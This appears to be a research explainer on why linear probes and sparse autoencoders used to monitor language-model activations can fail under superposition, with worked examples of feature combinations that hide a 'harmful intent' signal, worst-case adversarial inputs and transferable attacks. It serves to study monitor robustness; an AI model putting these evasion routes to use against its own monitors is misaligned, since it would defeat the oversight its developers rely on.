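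Researchers in compressed sensing have long known about this problem. *Sublinear Time, Measurement-Optimal, Sparse Recovery For All* (2010) distinguishes a "forall" guarantee, in which one set of random measurements works for all signals, from a weaker "foreach" guarantee, in which random measurements work for each signal separately. The foreach guarantee assumes that an adversary picks the signal without knowing the measurements. The paper notes that an adversary who sees how a system reacts to one signal may learn enough about the measurements to construct another signal that the measurements miss entirely.

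Partial knowledge falls in between. *L2/L2-foreach sparse recovery with low risk* (2013) considers an adversary who has at most about s bits of information about the measurements. About k log(m/k) + s/α measurements then keep the chance of failure to α. If the constants are again set to 1 and α is 1%, each bit the adversary learns requires another 100 dimensions. The result uses non-linear recovery, so this figure doesn't transfer to a linear probe, but it suggests that the protection weakens gradually as information leaks. Publishing a model's weights reveals the feature directions in principle, but matching directions to features is still hard, and the monitor's probe vector may remain secret.

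For users who aren't trying to evade the monitor, the typical case is a more natural guide than the worst case. But the typical-case guarantee assumes that feature directions are random relative to the combination of active features. A trained model's directions depend on which features occurred together in its training data, and in toy networks this made interference helpful for familiar combinations and potentially worse for rare ones. Borobia and colleagues prove a similar bound for random combinations, but they stress that its probability is also taken over random directions. Applying the bound to one fixed set of trained directions would require further conditions, which those directions may not meet. Vompa also describes the connection to the workings of language models as speculative. To find the typical interference in a particular model, a developer has to measure it on real text.

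### What the worst case implies for one monitor

A monitor needs only a score on the correct side of its threshold, but this takes almost as many dimensions as an accurate reading. Garg and colleagues extend their lower bound to features that are either on or off and to probes that each have their own threshold. Separating texts with a feature from texts without it, for every feature and every combination of up to k features, still takes about k² log(m/k)/log k dimensions. The same bound holds for probes with an offset and an increasing activation function. It does not cover detectors with another layer of computation, such as a small neural network.

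The theorem also doesn't identify which feature fails. If there are too few dimensions, some probe is wrong on some combination, but the proof shows this by counting, which doesn't reveal whether that probe is the one for harmful intent. In Elhage and colleagues' toy network, the most important features each had their own dimension and therefore no interference. The proof doesn't determine the direction of the error either. The k overlaps that share a sign may all be positive, which would expose the feature to spoofing but not to suppression.

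Borobia and colleagues provide an exact test for a single feature. Suppose the direction for harmful intent equaled the direction for tax plus the direction for cooking minus the direction for sailing. A text with harmful intent and sailing would then produce the same activation as a text with tax and cooking, so two active features would be enough to defeat any monitor. In general, they write the feature's direction as a weighted sum of the other directions, with weights between −1 and 1. They choose the weights to minimize the larger of two totals: the sum of the positive weights, and 1 plus the total size of the negative weights. That minimum, rounded up, is the number of active features at which linear detection breaks down.

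The weights are usually fractions. In that case, a weighted average of several activations with the feature equals a weighted average of several without it, but no two activations have to be identical. A linear score that classified every text correctly would have to put this shared average on both sides of its threshold, which is impossible, so any linear score misclassifies at least one of the texts. A non-linear detector might still classify them all correctly.

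How soon this happens depends on how easily the other directions can rebuild the feature's own. Borobia and colleagues measure this with a quantity called leverage, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages d/m across the features. A leverage of 1 means that the other directions can't rebuild it at all. For a feature with a leverage ℓ of at most 0.5, they prove that linear detection has broken down once the number of active features reaches

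1 + √((m − 1)·ℓ/(1 − ℓ)).

With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the average leverage is 0.0041 and the formula gives 66 active features after rounding up. For a feature of average leverage or less, no linear probe classifies every combination of up to 66 active features correctly, whatever its direction or threshold. The figure of 66 includes all the constants, unlike the 20,000 dimensions in the table. It also overestimates how many active features the monitor can handle. In one case where the formula predicted failure at 11 active features, the exact test gave a limit of 4.

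Random directions all have close to average leverage, so in a random arrangement nearly every feature would be exposed in this way. All 40 published dictionaries did slightly worse than random directions of the same shape, reaching guaranteed failure for at least one feature with 4 to 40 fewer active features. The formula rules out reliable linear detection of essentially every feature at the number of active latents these dictionaries were built for, even for the random directions. So although the theorem of Garg and colleagues guarantees only one exposed feature, a feature is probably exposed to some combination unless the model gives it an unusually large share of the space.

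If feature strengths have an upper limit, a low enough threshold still catches every harmful combination, but it also raises more false alarms. We can't determine from the geometry whether any prompt produces the combinations in these proofs.

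## Why sparse autoencoders misread unfamiliar combinations

In theory, non-linear recovery needs far fewer dimensions than linear probes do. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is non-linear, but it only approximates this recovery. As a result, in experiments with known features, a monitor built on an SAE usually does no better than a linear probe on combinations that defeat the probe.

### Many codes for one activation

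Let D, called the dictionary, be a matrix whose columns are the feature directions, and let the code a be a vector of m strengths, one per feature. The d-dimensional activation is then h = Da, and recovery means finding a from h and D. This gives d equations for m unknowns, and m is larger than d, so infinitely many codes fit. Adding any code that D maps to zero leaves the activation unchanged. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, such codes form a space of at least 995,904 dimensions.

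Almost all of the codes that produce a given activation have thousands of non-zero entries. If at most k features are active, one can narrow the choice by considering only codes with at most k non-zero entries. This identifies the active features only if exactly one such code produces the activation.

The restricted isometry property (RIP) guarantees this. A dictionary has the RIP of order s, with a constant δ between 0 and 1, if

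(1 − δ)‖a‖² ≤ ‖Da‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖a‖²

for every code a with at most s non-zero entries, where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The dictionary then roughly preserves the length of sparse codes. Two codes with at most k non-zero entries each differ in at most 2k entries, so the RIP of order 2k keeps their activations at least √(1 − δ) times as far apart as the codes themselves.

In the earlier collision, harmful intent plus sailing gives the same activation as tax plus cooking. This violates the RIP of order 4, because the two codes differ in four entries and D maps their difference to zero.

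Near-collisions are also a problem. Suppose the directions for "asks how to break into a server" and "asks how to protect a server" have a cosine of 0.9. Two texts that differ only in which of these features is active have codes 1.41 apart but activations only 0.45 apart. A monitor can still separate them, but a much smaller disturbance can hide the difference.

Nobody knows whether a trained model's directions have the RIP. *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, by Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), mentions a related exact condition, that every set of 2k or fewer directions is linearly independent, and notes that checking it is typically intractable.

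### Solving for each activation

The standard way to find the sparse code is to minimise

½‖h − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute strengths. The first term penalises codes that don't reproduce the activation, and the second penalises codes with a lot of active features. ISTA (the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm) starts from a = 0 and repeats the update

a ← S(a + ηDᵀ(h − Da))

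where η is a small step size. The residual h − Da is the part of the activation that the current code doesn't yet explain. Multiplying it by Dᵀ measures how well each feature direction matches that part. S then moves every entry towards zero by ηλ, and sets it to exactly zero if it would cross over.

Suppose harmful intent is active at strength 1 and tax at strength 2, and their directions overlap by −0.4 as before. Measured directly against the activation, harmful intent reads only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. With η = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, and leaving out all other features, ISTA gives these strengths:

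| Update | Harmful intent | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 1.36 |
| Limit | 0.83 | 1.83 |

As the estimate for tax grows, ISTA subtracts more of tax's contribution from the activation, and the harmful intent becomes detectable. The estimates converge to values 0.17 below the true strengths because of the sparsity penalty. A linear probe could also cancel tax by tilting its direction, but it can cancel only a limited set of directions, which is the same for every input. ISTA corrects for whichever features it finds active in each activation.

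FISTA (fast ISTA) adds momentum, so each update also continues some way in the direction of the previous one. Its error in the objective shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of updates. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, it usually takes 100 to 300 updates per activation, which is a lot for a monitor that has to process every token.

### What a single pass leaves out

An SAE's encoder computes z = σ(Eh + c) once. The first ISTA update has the same form when strengths can't be negative, with E = ηDᵀ and every entry of c equal to −ηλ. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) therefore treats an SAE as a one-layer version of LISTA, a network whose layers are ISTA updates with learned weights. Training can find better weights than ηDᵀ, but the encoder has no later step in which to subtract the part of h it has already explained.

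With a ReLU or a fixed cutoff, each latent is a linear probe followed by a filter. If eᵢ is the encoder's row of weights for latent i, the latent's value before the filter is

Σⱼ aⱼ(eᵢ·vⱼ) + cᵢ

and the interference is the same as for a probe. In the tax example, an encoder whose rows equal the feature directions gives harmful intent a value of 0.2. If the latent's cutoff is 0.3, it outputs zero, and whatever classifier reads the latents gets no sign of the harmful intent.

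A TopK encoder can drop a latent even when no directions overlap. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced this design, which keeps the k largest latent values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 3 and a text contains four features whose directions are all at right angles: French at 2, a request for a table at 1.5, tax at 1.2 and harmful intent at 0.5. Harmful intent comes fourth, so its latent outputs zero. Without the table request, it would output 0.5. A monitor could avoid this by reading the value before the selection, but that value is just the score of a linear probe.

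Overlaps make displacement more likely, because interference can lift the latents of absent features above those of weak ones that are present. Makhzani and Frey prove that a TopK encoder that uses the feature directions as its weights picks the right latents if

kμ ≤ a_min / (2a_max)

where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions, and a_min and a_max are the strengths of the weakest and strongest active features. At worst, interference lowers the reading of a present feature by kμa_max and raises that of an absent one by the same amount, so the condition keeps the two groups apart. *Learning Simple Thresholded Features with Sparse Support Recovery* (2018) proves the same condition for strengths that can be negative.

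With k = 50 and equally strong features, the guarantee requires that no overlap exceed 0.01. If the weakest feature is a tenth as strong as the strongest, the limit falls to 0.001. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by 0.016, so the guarantee applies in neither case.

A single pass often works even when the condition isn't met, because the condition covers the worst case, in which all the interference points the same way. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) shows that a threshold finds the active features with high probability when they form a random combination and their strengths don't vary widely. A weakly represented intent among several strong topics fits these assumptions poorly, because the strengths differ widely.

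BatchTopK SAEs can avoid the displacement problem. They select latents across a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary from one input to the next (*Beyond SAEs*, 2026). If developers then run the SAE with a fixed threshold, latents no longer displace one another.

Real SAEs also lose latents when a phrase becomes more specific. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put up to five adjectives in front of a noun, as in "This is a yellow shovel", and checked which of the noun's latents stayed active. Across 200 such sequences, typically 20–60% of the latents active for the bare noun switched off, and the losses grew with each adjective. Bolik and colleagues point out that a TopK encoder can't avoid this, since each new latent has to replace an old one. But their main results come from a Gemma 3 model and an SAE with learned cutoffs, where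 replacement can't be the cause.

Interference may not be the main cause either. Of the lost latents that had been active at an earlier layer, about 80% had values near zero at the noun, and few were strongly negative. Bolik and colleagues consider interference alone unlikely to explain losses of this size. The model may represent a yellow shovel differently from a shovel. Either way, a monitor that relied on one of those latents would have failed to detect the noun.

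### The amortisation gap

Using one trained encoder instead of a fresh calculation for each activation is called amortisation, and the accuracy this loses is the amortisation gap. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that an SAE whose encoder is one linear map followed by a ReLU always has such a gap, because it can't recover every code, however long it trains. The proof assumes that there are more features than dimensions but enough dimensions for exact sparse recovery, that the dictionary has the restricted isometry property (RIP), and that any combination of up to k features can occur, with k at least 2.

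The proof compares inputs with one active feature to inputs with two. When the encoder receives each feature alone at strength 1, its values before the ReLU form an m × m table with one row per input. For the output to be right, every diagonal entry must be 1. The other entries can be zero or negative, since the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

When features 1 and 2 are active together, their rows add up before the ReLU. Latent 1 should still equal 1, so feature 2 must contribute exactly zero to it. The same holds for every pair of features, so the table must have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which makes all m rows independent. The encoder can't produce this table, because it computes every row from activations with only d entries, so at most d rows can be independent, and d is smaller than m.

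The pentagon network ran into this problem when two features that aren't neighbours erased each other.

The theorem requires exact strengths and doesn't give the size of the errors. A monitor only requires a latent to be on the correct side of a threshold, so it could still work if the errors are small.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, extend the result from exact strengths to the probability that a feature is present. They assume on-or-off features and random noise in the activation. If a feature's direction overlaps with another's without being parallel to it, no function of a single weighted sum gives the right probability for every activation, because the evidence for one feature depends on how likely the others are. For example, wet grass could mean rain or a sprinkler, and a wet roof makes the sprinkler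 less likely because it suggests rain, even though the sprinkler never touches the roof. Their result covers ReLU encoders and those with fixed cutoffs, but not TopK, where a latent's output depends on all the others.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between its latents and the true strengths, where 1 is perfect. Even when they trained the encoders directly on the true strengths, an SAE encoder scored about 0.1 lower than a network with a wide hidden layer. When they supplied the true dictionary instead, optimising the code separately for each activation did best. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. They didn't test TopK encoders or encoders with learned cutoffs, and their features were active independently of one another, which is seldom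 true of text.

### Combinations missing from training

These tests drew training and test data from the same distribution. Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied compositional shift, in which familiar features appear together in new combinations. One feature represents the monitored concept, and the task is to tell whether its strength exceeds 0.5. The features active alongside it always come from the first half of the feature list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. The second-half features do occur in training, but only when the monitored feature is absent.

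This makes the test harder than novelty alone would. A classifier can learn during training that second-half features indicate that the monitored feature is absent, but in the test they always appear with it. A monitor could learn the same false association if tax came up in its harmless training examples but never in its harmful ones.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues work out by hand what happens to a linear probe with three features in two dimensions. The training data pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, while the test data pair feature 1 with feature 3. A probe that is perfect on the training data has to ignore feature 2, so its vector is at right angles to that feature's direction. In the arrangement they analyse, feature 3 then always lowers the score, so all of the probe's errors are missed detections. If the feature vectors are 120 degrees apart and the first is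 twice as long as the others, their formula gives 75% accuracy on the new pair, and the probe misses half of the cases it should flag.

The larger experiments used random directions and 50 to 10,000 features, with 10 active at a time. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained the same kind of simple classifier on the codes from each method. Guessing would be right half the time on the new combinations.

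FISTA with the true dictionary reached about 0.97 accuracy at every size, so the activations contain the information needed to read the new combinations. Superposition therefore doesn't make the other methods' failures unavoidable.

But no developer has the true dictionary of a language model. When FISTA learned its dictionary from the data, by alternating between updating the codes and the directions, it scored 0.92 with up to 500 features, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With more features, dictionary learning failed and the method scored lower than the probe. At 10,000 features, the correlation between its codes and the true strengths was only about 0.3.

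SAEs had no consistent advantage over a linear probe at any size, and more training data didn't help them much. With 100 features and at least 1,000 training examples, FISTA with a learned dictionary scored 0.88, the linear probe scored 0.68, and every SAE scored below the probe. With 5,000 features, the SAEs mostly activated the wrong latents. A ReLU encoder activated about 120 latents when 10 should have been active, and fewer than 1% of those 120 matched active features. A TopK encoder activated the right number of latents, but only 3% of them were correct.

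The differences between methods are small on real language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran eight text-classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic, on activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B. FISTA with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8% accuracy, a linear probe 95.6% and a TopK SAE 94.6%. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, FISTA got 92.4% and the other two 92.2%. The order matches the synthetic experiments, but the tests on these two models didn't hold out any combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark does this for natural-language concepts. The large failures on new combinations have therefore appeared only in synthetic data, and it is still unknown whether SAEs trained on language models fail in the same way.

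### The encoder or the dictionary

Researchers disagree about which part of an SAE is to blame. O'Neill and colleagues stress the encoder. If they are right, a developer could keep an existing SAE's dictionary, run FISTA on it in place of the encoder, and get a better monitor. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried this. With most types of SAE, the swap barely changed how well the codes matched the true features. The correlation stayed at about 0.15 to 0.4, whereas FISTA with a dictionary it had learned itself reached 0.75 to 0.95. They conclude that the learned dictionary is the main limit, because its directions are wrong and no search for the best code can repair that. (David Klindt is an author of both papers, so this is partly a researcher revising an earlier view.)

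The TopK SAE was an exception in the small experiments. With 100 features, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and its codes were about as good as those of FISTA with a learned dictionary. With 5,000 features, neither SAEs nor FISTA found the right directions, and cosine similarities were about 0.2 to 0.35.

The paper's evidence that the encoder isn't the main cause is more mixed than its conclusion suggests. Its appendix reports that replacing the encoder with FISTA helped SAEs somewhat, most of all on new combinations. For example, with 5,000 features and a well-chosen sparsity penalty, the swap raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs. The appendix also attributes the poor results of SAEs when dimensions are plentiful to the encoder, although that experiment didn't separate the encoder's effect from the dictionary's.

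An encoder with more capacity can also overfit the combinations in its training data. In the example with three features in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer to an SAE's encoder. It then recovered the familiar pairs almost perfectly, but it assigned every input with the new pair to one of the familiar ones. The theorem of O'Neill and colleagues doesn't cover this error, because it concerns what a one-layer encoder can compute. This encoder had enough capacity, but its training included no examples of the new pair.

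Both groups can be right about their own experiments, because the encoder limits accuracy when the dictionary is correct, but a better encoder helps little when the dictionary is badly wrong. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured part of the error due to the encoder by comparing a trained encoder with a method that also picks its latents in a single step but then recalculates their strengths to fit the activation as closely as possible. The two chose about 82% of the same latents, and recalculating the strengths lowered the relative reconstruction error by 0.024. This reduction is modest, but the comparison didn't include a full iterative search for the right latents, and it used an unusual kind of dictionary.

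Vafaii and colleagues, who again include Klindt, argue that the two errors make each other worse during training. The SAE adjusts its directions according to which latents the encoder switches on, so when the encoder confuses two overlapping features, the directions are adjusted wrongly. When they removed the interactions between overlapping latents from their own iterative method, the dictionaries it learned got worse as overlap increased. But iteration alone doesn't guarantee a good result. On Gemma-2-2B, their method detected concepts from a single latent with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a one-pass SAE and 75.1% for another iterative method.

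The training objective may also favour wrong directions. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, note that when only a few latents can be active at once, the dictionary that best reconstructs activations can have directions that each mix several concepts. More training would not correct this, because the mixed dictionary scores best on the objective. Their own experiments are on image models.

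In a monitor, an error in the dictionary is harder to notice than one in the encoder. A latent that mixes harmful intent with technical vocabulary may appear accurate on ordinary test data, where the two occur together, but fail to activate when a harmful request is written in plain language.

### What an adversary would add

Barin-Pacela and colleagues fixed in advance which features would go together in the test and drew the rest at random, so their accuracies are averages over many combinations, none chosen to make a particular SAE fail. An adversary would look for the combinations that cause the most errors. In the example with three features in two dimensions, the probe misses half of the cases on average, but it misses all of them when feature 3 is at full strength.

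An adversary would also care which latent is wrong and in which direction. An SAE that gets many latents wrong may still get the one for harmful intent right, and falsely activating that latent would only draw attention to the input. Overall recovery scores combine accidental errors across all latents and in both directions, so they are a poor measure of how easily someone could suppress a chosen latent.

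O'Neill and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare their theorem with earlier, more favourable results on one-layer encoders. The earlier results guarantee success on most codes drawn from a random distribution, whereas the theorem allows an adversary to choose the codes and guarantees only that some of them fail.

Recovery with the true dictionary is much safer in this respect. If the RIP holds, two different sparse codes never share an activation, even if an attacker chooses them. But the guarantee only covers a limited number of active features, and that limit can be small. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) proves that absent features stay switched off by a positive margin when someone slightly alters the input, if the number of active features is below (1 + 1/μ)/3, where μ is again the largest overlap. For a largest overlap of 0.1, that covers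 at most three active features, far fewer than a paragraph of ordinary text is likely to contain.

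## Experiments on interference and adversarial examples in toy and image models

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a network gives a different answer, although the correct answer stays the same. For example, adding faint noise to a photograph of a truck can make an image classifier label it a car. Formally, the altered input must lie within a small distance ε of the original, and the network's answers to the two must differ. Researchers have known about such inputs since 2013 and still disagree about what causes them.

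One proposed cause of adversarial examples is interference between features in superposition. Toy networks are useful for testing this because experimenters can set the amount of superposition and read every feature direction from the weights. None of the experiments tests a safety monitor. The nearest equivalent is a classifier's score for a single class, which is a weighted sum of the entries in an activation vector, like a linear probe's score. However, a classifier chooses the class with the highest score, while a monitor compares one score with a threshold.

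### Vulnerability rises with superposition

Elhage and colleagues were the first to test the idea. They used the toy network that compresses a list of feature values and rebuilds it. Because of interference, the output for one feature also depends slightly on many other inputs, and an attacker can change all of them at once.

The pentagon shows how much this helps an attacker. Before the offset and ReLU, the output for feature 1 is a weighted sum of the five inputs, with weights 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. For a change of a given size, the output moves most when the inputs change in proportion to these weights. The weight vector has length 1.58, so such a change of size 0.1 moves the output by 0.158, compared with 0.1 if feature 1 had a dimension to itself. The squared error is therefore 2.5 times as large. This ratio equals the number of features per dimension whenever the feature directions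 have length 1 and fill the space evenly, as they do here.

Elhage and colleagues allowed adversarial changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. The model's vulnerability to them rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. But they hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are convincing theories that don't involve it.

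Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis of Goodfire extended these experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, using data that ranged from every feature being active in every input to each feature being active in a tenth of inputs. The sparser the data, the more features the network stored and the more vulnerable it became. Under the type of attack Elhage and colleagues used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

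The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when the networks stored their features as pairs of opposite vectors. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others, even when the total amount of superposition is the same.

Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, because with fewer active features, fewer ReLUs let a change in the input through to the output. Sparse data should therefore make a network look less vulnerable.

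### The most damaging change to an input

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task for which they could calculate the correct answer after any change to the input. Each input contains some numbers for every class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network compresses the input into a few dimensions and computes a score for each class from the result. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one, so raising another class's total until it is the largest doesn't count.

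Because this network is linear, the most damaging change has a formula. Suppose an attacker wants class t to beat class s, and let w_t and w_s be the vectors that read out their scores. The lead of t over s is (w_t − w_s)·h. Raising input j adds a multiple of its direction vⱼ to the activation h, so it changes the lead in proportion to

vⱼ·(w_t − w_s)

For a change of a given total size, the lead grows most if the attacker changes each input in proportion to (w_t − w_s)·vⱼ, the overlap between that input's direction vⱼ and w_t − w_s. This overlap can be large even for inputs unrelated to either class. For a monitor with a single score, the corresponding overlap is w·vⱼ.

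Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in a plane. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1), so an attack from class 1 to class 2 has w_t − w_s = (−1, 1). If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), its dot product with w_t − w_s is zero, and the best attack doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If its direction is (0.71, −0.71), the dot product is −1.41, compared with −1 for class 1 and 1 for class 2. The best attack then changes the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for class 1 or class 2. Both networks represent three classes in two dimensions, so the amount of compression doesn't determine the attack by itself.

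To test the formula, Stevinson and colleagues ran a standard multi-step attack, which makes a series of small changes to the input, each in the direction that increases the network's error fastest. The cosine similarity between the attack's changes and those predicted by the formula was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. The similarity was zero for random changes. A version of the network with a ReLU on its scores gave almost the same results.

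This agreement shows that the attacks are efficient, but it doesn't show that the network is vulnerable. In a linear network, the direction that changes the lead fastest is exactly the one in the formula, so any attack that follows the gradient should find it. Independent researchers repeated the experiment in 2026 and got a similarity of 1.00 for all three sizes. They also found that attacks matched the formula when the network had no superposition, even though those attacks failed.

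The experiments that varied the compression are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned to put the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any of the sizes tested. The table gives the share of attacked inputs that networks with two or five dimensions classified correctly in the original experiment and the independent replication.

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
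|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Crowding matters much more here than the number of classes, though a task with more classes is also harder, which could explain some of the decline. The original networks scored 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but only 11.1% with eight classes in two. In the replication, the figures were 70.5% and 18.7%. The replicators attribute the differences from the original results mainly to longer training, which made some of their networks more robust, and to a stronger attack, which made others less robust.

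In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues kept the vector of one class at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then left the evidence for the protected class unchanged, as expected from the formula, because the protected direction has no overlap with w_t − w_s. An attacker could still make the protected class lose by using interference to raise another class's score. A monitor's score doesn't compete with other scores, so a probe vector without any overlaps would be completely safe from interference, but no other feature could use its dimension.

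### When attacks transfer to another model

An attacker who can't inspect a model may develop an attack on a different one and hope it also works on the target. Such attacks often do transfer between image classifiers, even when different people trained them with different designs. Interference may explain this, because the best attack depends only on the dot products between feature directions, and rotating all the directions together leaves these unchanged. Two networks whose feature directions are rotated copies of each other therefore have the same best attack.

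Stevinson and colleagues tested this with seven classes in two dimensions, controlling which classes had evidence in the same inputs. When the classes were independent, each training run produced a different arrangement, and only 5% of successful attacks on one network worked on another. When the classes came in pairs, 33% transferred, though this figure varied a lot between networks. When the classes formed a ring, with each tending to appear alongside its neighbours, every run produced nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

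The replicators found the same trend with somewhat different numbers, but their results raise doubts about one step of the explanation. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that features that often occur together move apart because this reduces interference between them. The replicators saw this only when the network had spare dimensions. Under heavier compression, such features moved together until they shared a direction. Prieto and colleagues saw something similar in their network of Wikipedia words, where "December" and "Christmas" overlapped.

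The proof requires both the feature directions and the vectors that read out the scores to match. For it to apply to monitors, two models would therefore have to represent text in the same way and have similar probes. Two developers who train probes on different examples could end up with quite different ones.

### Interference in image classifiers

In a real image classifier, many nonlinear layers lie between the pixels and the class scores, so the formula no longer gives the best attack. Stevinson and colleagues instead tested whether overlaps in the last layer predict an attack's side effects. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They predicted the effect on each such bystander class c from the last layer's weights alone, as w_c·(w_t − w_s), and compared this prediction with how strongly the pixel changes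 pushed that class's score.

They added a narrow layer just before the class scores to control the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation between prediction and effect was 0.89 when this layer had two dimensions. It fell to 0.81 with three, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. With 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the layer widened from 20 dimensions to 100.

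The classifier with the narrowest layer was also much less accurate than the one with the widest (59% compared with 89%), but this doesn't seem to explain the pattern. In ResNet-50, a different type of network, accuracy stayed between 94% and 98%, and the correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33. The effect also appeared without an artificial bottleneck. Training with a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions that the activations mostly used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

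However, the highest correlations should be compared with a baseline above zero, because any successful attack has to move the activation in a direction that favours the target class over the source. In a plane, random directions that do this have an average cosine of 0.64 with w_t − w_s. Some of the 0.89 is therefore due to the activation space having only two dimensions.

The more serious problem for the interference account is that widening the layer gave little protection against the attack. Going from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between class vectors from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, even though the classifier had become much better on ordinary images. Of the images it classified correctly without an attack, the share still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% with the narrowest layer to about 15% with the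 widest.

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue against a different explanation, that compressed networks are fragile because they have less capacity. Widening the layer, which adds capacity, raised accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar defects from 50% to 77% but hardly affected robustness to attacks. This supports their argument, but the same figures also show that removing most of the interference from the last layer did not make these classifiers robust.

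The vulnerability may come from interference in earlier layers. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attacker can exploit such interference at one layer after another, with each layer passing its errors on to the next. The vulnerability could also have a cause unrelated to superposition, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but that they haven't shown it to be necessary, since an attack uses whichever weakness requires the smallest change. A probe that reads a late layer may be vulnerable even if no features overlap there, because it would misread an input if earlier layers had already computed the wrong features.

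### Adversarial training and superposition

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked inputs paired with their correct answers. If superposition causes vulnerability, a network that learns to resist attacks should use less superposition. Elhage and colleagues tested this briefly, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Eliminating it completely required attacks 80% as large as the inputs.

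Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinarily trained ones. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the adversarially trained network had about half the average overlap between features. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, which also suggests that robustness depends on more than the amount of superposition.

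Nobody can count the features in a real image model, so Gorton and Lewis used SAEs to measure superposition indirectly. They took versions of ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. With the same number of active latents, SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis reason that activations are harder to reconstruct when they contain more features in superposition, so a lower error suggests less superposition. They could think of no other explanation. But an activation that varied along fewer dimensions, for example, would also be easier to reconstruct, even if just as many features shared each dimension.

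They also counted active SAE latents on 100,000 ordinary images and on attacked versions of them. At the last of ResNet18's four stages, an ordinary image activated 126 latents on average. A multi-step attack raised this to 351, whereas an attack that made only one step left it almost unchanged at 128. At the stage before, the counts were 73, 101 and 75. (Gorton and Lewis corrected their chart of these results in September 2025, because an error in the plotting code had exaggerated the differences.)

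We would expect this if strong attacks work by activating many interfering features, but another possible explanation is that the SAE inaccurately encodes activations unlike those in its training data. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments, ReLU encoders activated far too many latents even without an attack. The extra latents may therefore be SAE errors rather than features the image model represents.

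SAE reconstructions appear to keep most of what makes an attack work. In a preliminary test on a large image model, Stevinson and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer with their SAE reconstructions and ran the rest of the model. It still misclassified between 89% and 99% of the attacked images, depending on the layer.

Adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured superposition by counting effective features. They calculated each SAE latent's share of the total activity, took the entropy H of these shares, and used e^H as the count. A hundred equally active latents count as 100, and the count approaches 1 as one latent accounts for nearly all the activity. In toy networks, this measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights.

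In small image classifiers trained to distinguish two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, sometimes doubling it. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60%. The effect also depended on network size: networks with only eight hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the later ones gained many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity learn additional features that help resist attacks, while networks without spare capacity have to drop some.

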